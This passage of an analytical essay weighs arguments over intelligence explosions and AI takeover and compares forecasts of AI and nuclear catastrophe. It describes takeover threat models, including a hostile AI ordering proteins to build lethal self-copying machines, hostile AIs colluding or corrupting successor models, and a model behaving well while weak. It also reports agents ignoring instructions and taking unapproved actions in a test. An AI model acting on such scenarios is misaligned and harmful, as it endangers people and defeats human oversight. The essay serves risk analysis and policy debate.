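*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically. Each AI takes some time to design and train the next one, and ability can become infinite only if that time shrinks towards zero. Suppose ability doubles with each generation, and generations take 24 months, then 12, then 6, and so on. Ability would become infinite after four years. If every generation took at least a month, ability would never become infinite, but after about four years it would still be doubling every month, or growing about 4,000-fold a year, until it reached some other limit.

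Thorstad also argues that better hardware has brought only modest gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in the programs' ratings.

However, chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning, and neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring skill. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it also undermines predictions that AI will become a thousand times as intelligent as people, because it's unclear what that number would mean.

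Recent evidence on whether AI can do AI research is mixed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave an AI agent six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions. They scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

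The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An OpenAI model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. But two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading text written by AI, and newer models may do better.

AI agents did much better on the Navier–Stokes problem, where a computer could check the proof. Their solution is strong evidence that AI ability is not capped at the human level. The rejected papers suggest that judging which experiments are worth doing is still a bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* forecasts that such friction will make AI progress look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

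### Is a brain only one part of a system?

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, tools and a culture. He says a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He adds that today's cleverest people don't take over the world. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that improving one part makes another the bottleneck.

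Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He argued that the failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that people can't reach the Moon. Human brains are all about the same size and design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. His favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch in three days and surpassed every human player.

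Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. This is true only if every possible problem is equally likely, as in a universe without patterns, where past observations wouldn't help predict future ones. An AI has to work only in our universe, which is full of patterns. Someone who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times in a row, for example, would sensibly bet on heads again.

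Chollet's point about bottlenecks is stronger. One participant in a forum discussion, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, thought it was the only valid argument in his essay. Even Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster. AlphaGo Zero was also an unusually favourable case, because it could easily play millions of games and always knew who had won. Mathematics has similar advantages. AI's recent successes there weaken Chollet's argument from the limits of clever people, but they don't show how an AI would learn to run a country.

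### Would a cleverer AI be more powerful?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the idea of a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also co-wrote the study with the two rejected papers, think the word "intelligence" obscures a gap in the argument. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them as dividing intelligence into "capability and power". Capability is how well a system does a task, and power is how much it can change the world. People today have much the same brains as Stone Age hunters but vastly more power, because they have better tools and institutions.

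Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's influence to spread slowly, in three stages. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use it is diffusion. The last stage can take decades. In slides about the future of work, Narayanan suggests that radiologists have kept their jobs even though nobody has identified a skill at which they outperform AI. He and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

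Slow diffusion is weak protection against an attacker, though. A law firm can take years to decide whether to buy a program, but an AI that breaks into the firm's computers doesn't need its approval. Diffusion could also help an AI with hostile goals gain power, if companies and armies gradually let AI make more of their decisions.

Yudkowsky thinks better understanding can produce power in ways that others wouldn't recognise. Someone who saw the design for an air conditioner in 1517 couldn't have known it would cool a house, because nobody knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since nobody in 1517 had the factories or electricity to build and run an air conditioner.

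Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful, since AI has beaten professional canvassers at raising money for charity. However, giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests. The distinction between capability and power is a good reason to expect delays, but it doesn't show that a capable AI would stay weak.

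### How far ahead can anyone plan?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument in a 2022 essay. They accept that AI may far outperform people at tasks with quick, clear results. But they argue that taking over the world would require plans that last for years, and the longer a plan lasts, the more it depends on events that nobody can predict. People could also use AI for the short tasks, so an AI with its own long-term goals would compete against people with equally good tools.

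Greater intelligence might help less over long periods because small errors in a forecast can grow quickly. Suppose they double every three days. Information a thousand times more accurate would then extend an equally good forecast by only about 30 days, because errors grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings. Information a million times more accurate would extend it by about 60 days. If politics and war are like this, even an enormous advantage in intelligence wouldn't let an AI foresee how a ten-year plan would turn out.

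A hostile AI's plan could work without predicting everything. Money, computers and allies are useful in almost any future, so the AI could collect them and change course when something unexpected happened. It would need to recover from surprises better than its opponents. People's own AI tools would help them only if they could trust those tools. If their assistants ran on the same hostile model, the two sides wouldn't be equally matched.

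For now, AI is weak at long projects because it manages time poorly, a simpler problem than unpredictability. METR's time horizons have grown to about a day, but when agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had six days, they rushed the early exploration, ignored instructions about how to spend their time and finished with hours left over. Better training might fix these faults, but it wouldn't make a chaotic world predictable. If Barak and Edelman are right, AI should keep getting better at long projects that depend mostly on its own work, while its advantage stays small in long contests against people.

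### Do new weapons need years of testing?

In one scenario Yudkowsky has described, an AI with no army or factories emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins. They form a tiny device that builds self-copying machines, which spread through the air and kill everyone at once.

In *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply, Sokolsky objects that this would require several new technologies to work almost without trial and error. Sokolsky acknowledges that people sometimes build things quickly, as when Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But Moderna relied on decades of earlier work, and Sokolsky thinks entirely new technologies are a better guide.

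| Technology | Starting point | End point | Years, according to Sokolsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | The Wright brothers start work | Mass production | 27 |
| Submarines | *Nautilus*, 1800 | *Hunley*, able to sink a warship, 1863 | 63 |
| Nuclear weapons | Einstein's theory of relativity | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 40 |
| mRNA vaccines | First synthetic mRNA, 1984 | Mass production | 36 |
| LED lighting | Experimental devices | Commercial lighting | At least 30 |

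Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people. Sokolsky still expects the AI to kill people after spending those decades persuading them to let it run supply chains and experiments.

The length of some of these delays depends heavily on the starting date chosen. Factories built tens of thousands of aeroplanes during the First World War, less than 20 years after the Wright brothers began. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, so the bomb took less than seven years from the discovery that made it practical. Commenters on the post also pointed out that few people had worked seriously on submarines for much of those 63 years, and that other inventions weren't possible until better materials were available. An AI would start with everything scientists have learned since.

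Even so, weapons need physical tests and materials. According to a comment that Sokolsky quotes, a chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a plant that already has the right machines. Some sceptics therefore think most of the danger depends on whether a superintelligence could make logistics trivial, for example by building self-copying machines out of air and sunlight. It then wouldn't need mines, ports or power grids. Otherwise, it would depend on people for years, and they would have time to notice what it was doing, bargain with it or shut it down.

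An AI could shorten the wait by simulating experiments, running many at once or using existing laboratories. Sokolsky's critics expect programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to keep improving, and suggest that an AI could avoid proteins whose behaviour is hard to predict. But the accuracy of a simulation is limited by the knowledge used to build it, and experiments can't be run at the same time if each one depends on the result of the last.

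If thinking, fundraising and organising took up nine-tenths of a 30-year project and an AI could do them instantly, the remaining tests would take three years. That is much less than Sokolsky's estimate but much more than the days or weeks in the fastest scenarios. One commenter noted that secrecy would make the work slower and human cooperation would make it faster. A hostile AI would have to choose between speed and secrecy, because the more laboratories it used, the more people could find out what it was making.

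AI's results in mathematics are weak evidence about whether it could invent a new weapon, and its results in other sciences are less impressive. Turing Post describes *ASI-Bench*, a set of sixty research projects from eleven sciences. Models did far worse when the testers removed the written procedure, and removing the method's name as well made little further difference. The models were much better at carrying out a known method than at devising one, and an AI inventing a new weapon would have no procedure to follow.

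The objection is weakest for weapons that already exist, because an AI that tricked a government into firing its missiles wouldn't have to invent or test anything.

### Could rivals hold it back?

Even a very capable AI might face others that were nearly as good. Thorstad points out, and Bostrom agrees, that if superintelligence emerged slowly, rival projects would have more time to compete for power, and people would have more time to learn how such systems behave. Theft could also narrow a lead. Unlike a fleet of aircraft carriers, a trained model is a set of files that can be copied, so spies could wipe out a lead of several years in a day if they had the chips to run it.

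Self-improvement would have the opposite effect, because it would widen the gap between the leading AI and one a few months behind. MIRI's reply to Chollet also gives an example of one strong mind beating many weaker ones. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four strong players. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, whereas in a real conflict thousands of opponents would usually have more money, chips and soldiers than one.

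A more serious worry is that rival AIs might side with each other against people. Suppose two hostile AIs each have a 10% chance of taking over alone but a 50% chance together. If they agreed to split the world equally, each could expect a quarter of it instead of a tenth. People could break up the alliance by promising to reward an AI that exposed the plot. But the AI would have to value the reward more than its expected quarter of the world, and believe that people would keep their promise.

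Some rival AIs might not need to bargain because they would already share goals. If someone in another country stole a copy of a hostile model, the copy would have the original's goals and could become its ally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a single hostile AI could deliberately corrupt every later AI it helped build. Rival AIs would check each other best if different people had built them separately and none had helped train the others.

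In the team experiments of 2026, agents with different users shared resources badly. This provides little evidence about whether hostile AIs would join forces, because none of the agents was trying to seize power.

Rivals that kept each other in check would prevent any one from dominating the world, but might not prevent a catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped each other from ruling the world, and in the process built most of the 70,000 nuclear warheads that existed in the 1980s.

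### What would count as evidence against the scenarios?

One commenter on *Contra EY* doubted that people would have more than a year to live once an AI could plan as well as most accountants. Another asked what sign would settle the question while there was still time to act, since nobody wants a bet they can win only if everyone dies. The only suggestion was an AI that took over a major computing centre for some days before anyone noticed, and the person who suggested it didn't think it would settle the matter. Yudkowsky does have a bet on the end of the world with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100 in advance. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world before 2030. The bet shows that Yudkowsky is sincere, but it provides no evidence before it ends.

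The scenarios partly cause this difficulty, because a hostile AI might behave well while it was weak, which makes good behaviour seem to prove nothing. But if bad behaviour is evidence that an AI is hostile, good behaviour is at least slight evidence that it isn't. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 50% chance of being hostile, and that hostile models misbehave in 30% of tests and safe ones in 5%. They should raise their estimate to 86% if the model misbehaves in a test and lower it to 42% if it behaves well. Anyone who stays at 50% after a long series of good results is assuming that hostile models never slip up.

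The sceptics' position can also be hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that *AI as Normal Technology* states a worldview rather than defending a proposition. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that it's hard to find middle ground with the *AI 2027* forecasters because the two sides have such different assumptions about how technology changes society. A year of slow AI progress could look like proof that AI is a normal technology to one side and like a pause before an intelligence explosion to the other.

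Growth figures alone can't settle the argument. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that nobody can confirm or rule out unlimited growth from measurements over a short period without already knowing what kind of curve it follows. World population, for example, grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would be infinite by 2026. The population this year is a little over 8 billion.

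Researchers can still test many of the steps separately.

| Step | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own improvement | Progress slows even though AI does nearly all the research | Each generation arrives sooner and improves more, without more chips |
| Intelligence brings power | Much more capable models do no better at running companies or negotiating against skilled people | Their advantage grows as the contests get longer |
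| New inventions need little testing | AI's designs fail in the laboratory about as often as people's | Complex new designs usually work the first time |
| A lead lasts | Rivals keep catching up within months | The gap between first and second place keeps growing |

None of these results would be decisive alone, but several together should change people's minds. Researchers also study nuclear winter one step at a time, and nobody has observed one of those either. But they can study real fires and harvests, whereas nobody can observe how a superintelligence would treat people until one exists.

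## How do forecasts of AI risk compare with forecasts of nuclear war?

Most numerical forecasts of AI risk and nuclear war are hard to compare, because AI researchers usually make the forecasts about AI and nuclear specialists make the ones about war. If the forecasts differ, the difference could come from the risks or from the people making the forecasts. Very few studies have asked the same people about both risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, ran the main one in 2022.

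### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Of its 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI and nuclear weapons. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They could win money for accuracy and for persuading others.

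Some forecasts can't be checked until 2100, which is too late to award a prize. For questions about dates after 2030, participants therefore also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and received higher scores for closer predictions.

A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table shows median forecasts. The nuclear figures come from a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the AI figures come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

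| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
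| Nuclear extinction | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe suggests that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in six AI catastrophes. These ratios are rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

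The participants' written arguments help explain the difference. Many noted that a nuclear war would mostly strike the northern hemisphere and spare remote places. An AI might use up resources that people need or make the Earth uninhabitable. Sceptics answered that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill millions of people in deserts and jungles.

For the period to 2030, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause either a catastrophe or human extinction. For the period to 2050, they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, but nuclear weapons were still more likely to cause a catastrophe.

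The experts' medians for 2100 rank AI first on both outcomes, but this comparison is weaker because the nuclear figures come from 13 nuclear specialists and the AI figures from about 30 AI specialists. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, so a more pessimistic group would make its own subject look more dangerous. The superforecasters judged both risks, so their ranking is more informative even if their percentages are wrong.

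### Why did the forecasters disagree so much?

According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%. The forecasters disagreed less about nuclear war, and much of that disagreement was about nuclear winter.

Four months of discussion barely changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that supported their views because they couldn't be proven wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

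The mix of participants probably affected the forecasts too. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays much attention to AI risk. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Predicting others' answers well could be a sign of better judgement, but superforecasters also had an advantage in guessing each other's views because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

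Some of the disagreement was about whether very capable AI would arrive at all. During the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who later answered a survey gave a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In the survey, they gave 1%, assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070.

### How well did they judge AI progress?

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts predate the recent advances in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later compared forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance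 by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The institute's check doesn't support the conclusion that the experts were also right about the danger. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. But the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk depended partly on expecting slow progress, and they were wrong about that.

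Superforecasters have since changed their expectations about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The median date, if that happened, was 2047, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then. However, the definition covers only non-physical work, so it is easier to meet than the one in the 2022 survey. If superforecasters still think that such AI would multiply the risk of extinction, their estimates of extinction risk from AI should now be higher than in 2022.

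### What do newer forecasts say?

In the largest recent study of nuclear war forecasts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%.

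The superforecasters' answer doesn't fit well with the results of the 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster then gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 800 million people by 2050. Two years later, the median was lower, even though the event had to kill only at least about 10 million. The later study's shorter period, about 20 years instead of 28, isn't enough to explain the difference. Different people took part, and a few cautious or gloomy forecasters can easily shift numbers this small.

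The newest comparable figures for AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June 2026. It used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, and experts considered two possible futures: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

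| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | About 67% |

The survey had no separate question about nuclear war. But if AI accounts for two-thirds of the risk, the remaining third covers pandemics and everything else as well as nuclear war without AI. In the rapid future, the median expert would therefore rank AI above nuclear war for catastrophe as well as extinction. In the slow future, nuclear war could still rank above AI. Some forecasters thought AI would be involved in nearly every kind of disaster, so a nuclear war that AI helped to start might count as an AI catastrophe.

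These experts don't seem more worried than those of 2022. Their 10% forecast, which assumes rapid progress, is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in the tournament without that assumption. They thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

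### Ord and the surveys of AI researchers

The best-known individual estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI, one in a thousand from nuclear war, and one in six from all causes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins quote his caveat that the numbers show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

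Ord counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies. The tournament left that outcome out. This may be one reason why Ord rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk is only five times as high for AI as for nuclear war. These two ratios are far apart, although Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks.

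In an older survey, from 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause extinction by 2100, and a 1% chance that nuclear war would. They also gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a billion people, which suggests they expected an AI that could do that to kill everyone.

Other people have tried to build up an estimate from its parts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for four steps by 2070:

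- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
- Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build than versions that do but look attractive anyway (40%).
- Some of the AIs in use then seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

The product of the four figures is about 14%, and lowering each figure by ten percentage points would cut it to about 6%. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%. Another writer, Fodor, estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, a ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's 5%.

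Surveys of AI researchers are larger but don't compare AI with war. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something equally bad, depending on how the question was worded. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points to a stranger effect of wording in the same survey. Respondents expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047, but not to be able to automate all human labour until 2116. It is hard to see how both answers could reflect careful thought about the same future.

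*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They expected dangerous capabilities to be among the sources of the most severe harm in the next five years. The experts ranked AI risks against each other, so the results can't show whether any AI risk is worse than nuclear war.

### Which risk has the higher expected toll?

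If nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing 1 billion people and hostile AI has a 0.4% chance of killing all 8.2 billion, nuclear war has the higher expected toll, at 50 million deaths compared with about 33 million for AI.

The tournament's medians put the two risks closer together. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed 10% of people, the superforecasters' figures for 2100 would imply about 38 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons and 46 million from AI. If such catastrophes killed 20% on average, the figures would be about 70 million from nuclear weapons and 60 million from AI. Which risk has the higher expected death toll therefore depends on how deadly a typical nuclear war would be, and that depends largely on the unsettled science of soot and famine.

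Counting future generations changes the result much more. In the first example, if extinction would prevent 100 billion future births and each counts as much as a death, the expected loss from AI rises to about 430 million. The expected loss from nuclear war stays at 50 million if the survivors recover. Even if one nuclear war in 54 led to extinction, as the superforecasters' medians imply, that loss would rise only to about 150 million.

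Even with a much smaller future, AI overtakes nuclear war once about 4.3 billion future people count, roughly the number born in 33 years at today's rate. But many people reject the premise that future people count, because someone who is never born doesn't suffer or lose anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also describe critics who think a focus on hypothetical future lives draws attention away from disasters that are already harming people.

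### How good is the evidence behind the numbers?

Nuclear forecasters have some history to work from, but not much. In the tournament, the most common starting point was that no nuclear catastrophe had ever happened. Some forecasters applied the "rule of three" to this record. Under this rule, if something hasn't happened in n years, its yearly chance is probably below 3/n. After 77 years, that gives a limit of about 4% a year. This limit does little to narrow the forecast, because a 4% yearly risk would make a catastrophe almost certain by 2100.

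Other forecasters started from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or from near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. If there were 20 near misses, each with a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was about 18%, compared with only 2% if each had a 0.1% chance. Forecasters have no good way to choose between these figures, and governments may have kept other near misses secret.

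Even skilled forecasters can disagree widely about a specific event. In March 2022, eight forecasters estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London during the next month. Their estimates ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

People also handle very small probabilities badly. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower. One employee said the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee expected practised forecasters to be less affected, though nobody has shown by how much.

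The evidence on hostile AI is weaker still, because it includes no near misses of comparable scale. AI agents took unapproved actions in a British government test in July 2026, but these did no known harm, and nobody can say how far they were from causing a catastrophe. The lack of near misses is only slightly reassuring, since AI able to cause a catastrophe may not exist yet.

Examining today's models directly can at least show whether they are dangerous now. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. A model is misaligned if its goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It wasn't confident that the company's methods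 would detect a higher risk. The review's conclusion covers one company's models in one month, and the main reason for it will weaken as the models become more capable.

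## Should superintelligence be treated as a separate risk?

If METR is right that Anthropic's models pose little danger mainly because their capabilities are limited, companies and governments have to decide how capable AI can become before they step in. If superintelligence is a separate risk, the most important point to step in is just before AI reaches it. But if superintelligence is only a stronger version of the danger from human-level AI, the same precautions should begin earlier and tighten as AI improves.

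Treating superintelligence as a separate risk matters only if it changes what people do. Guarding nuclear launch systems makes sense either way, but a worldwide halt to AI development would require large sacrifices and is hard to justify unless superintelligence is possible and fairly near.

### Prevention before recovery

Much of what limits the harm of a war works after the fighting starts. If people couldn't deter, bargain with or outlast a superintelligence, they would have to prevent the danger from arising.

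Suppose, as before, that nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing 1 billion people and hostile AI has a 0.4% chance of killing all 8.2 billion. An emergency food plan that saved half the war's victims would cut the war's expected toll from 50 million deaths to 25 million. No such plan would help once the AI had won, so the only way to reduce AI's expected toll would be to lower the 0.4% chance.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief behind this argument the "extinction doctrine". People who hold it expect that nobody could regain control of a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human interests. Others, who hold a "dominance doctrine", expect that the first state to build superintelligence will control it and be able to overpower everyone else. Both groups have reason to treat superintelligence as a special threshold, unlike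 people who expect AI to take over many jobs without threatening civilisation.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to prepare an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments could build it before they agreed on whether to use it. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape control would find the switch useful against terrorism. But the power to monitor and stop AI development everywhere could be abused, and they rate the plan as having a medium risk of locking in something harmful, such as a global dictatorship.

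### Would a line at superintelligence come too late?

Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe with much less than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Sotala calls this lower level a "major strategic advantage", which is enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". For example, an AI could destroy both civilisation and itself without ever ruling the world.

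An AI might also turn against its developers without wanting to rule anything. In Sotala's summary of the chapter, it might only want more freedom to act and protection from stronger AIs. It might therefore act sooner than one waiting until it could win outright. It could also misjudge its chances and kill hundreds of millions of people in a failed attack.

Sotala concludes that the crucial abilities could appear at any level between today's specialised systems and superintelligence. Suppose AI's ability doubled every six months, and AI could cause a catastrophe at one-eighth of the level that counts as superintelligence. A rule that took effect only at superintelligence would come 18 months too late.

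This is a strong argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that the same measures would work at every level of AI capability. After a failed attack by a human-level AI, people could shut down data centres, repair the damage and change how they build AI. Superintelligence could need extra precautions.

### Resilience to many kinds of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, and they think governments should avoid building policy around one scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, including harm nobody predicted. Hospitals with better-protected computers, for example, would be safer from criminals, foreign spies and escaped AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because this would concentrate power and create single points of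 failure.

Resilience is attractive because it helps even if the forecasts are wrong. But Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive technology would be enough, because some harms, such as those from biological weapons, are much easier to cause than to defend against. Recovery is also possible only if there are survivors and they are still in control.

Resilience and prevention can conflict too. If many independent groups have powerful models, defenders can use them and no single company decides who is protected. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. People who think superintelligence is unlikely will worry more about concentrated power, while those who think it is near will worry more about losing the ability to stop.

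### Is superintelligence a distraction?

Some critics say talk of superintelligence distracts from nuclear war and the harm AI already does. If CNN's account of the Chinese ship is right, an ordinary chatbot's mistake nearly caused a military confrontation, and the remedy was for officials to check their sources.

In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats, and that AI can be one at the same time. They think AI is unusual because so much money goes into making it more capable. Investors aren't spending tens of billions of dollars on deadlier viruses, and private companies aren't competing to build larger nuclear bombs. They compare AI companies to power companies that earn more the further they enrich their uranium, but would ignite the atmosphere at some unknown level of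 enrichment.

The world can face several threats at once, but ministers and legislators still have to divide their time between them. The point about investment is more persuasive, because it gives a reason to expect this danger to grow quickly if nobody acts. But the uranium comparison holds only if AI has a lethal threshold, which is what sceptics dispute.

The distraction argument is therefore mostly a disagreement about probability. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. Anyone who believes that should put AI ahead of almost everything else. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 could reasonably give nuclear war at least as much attention.

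### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) apply ideas from nuclear strategy to superintelligence. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' weapons, and that no rival would trust a promise not to. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage such a project before it succeeded. The sabotage could begin covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to race to build superintelligence.

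The threat is meant to deter governments, which have cities to protect and can negotiate. It would have to work before a superintelligence existed, so it could succeed even if a superintelligence itself couldn't be deterred.

The nuclear comparison holds in some respects. Under both systems, each side stays safe partly by remaining vulnerable to the other. Large data centres also use so much electricity and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide, as missile silos are. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, notes that AI is software, advances unusually fast and is controlled mainly by private companies, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on.

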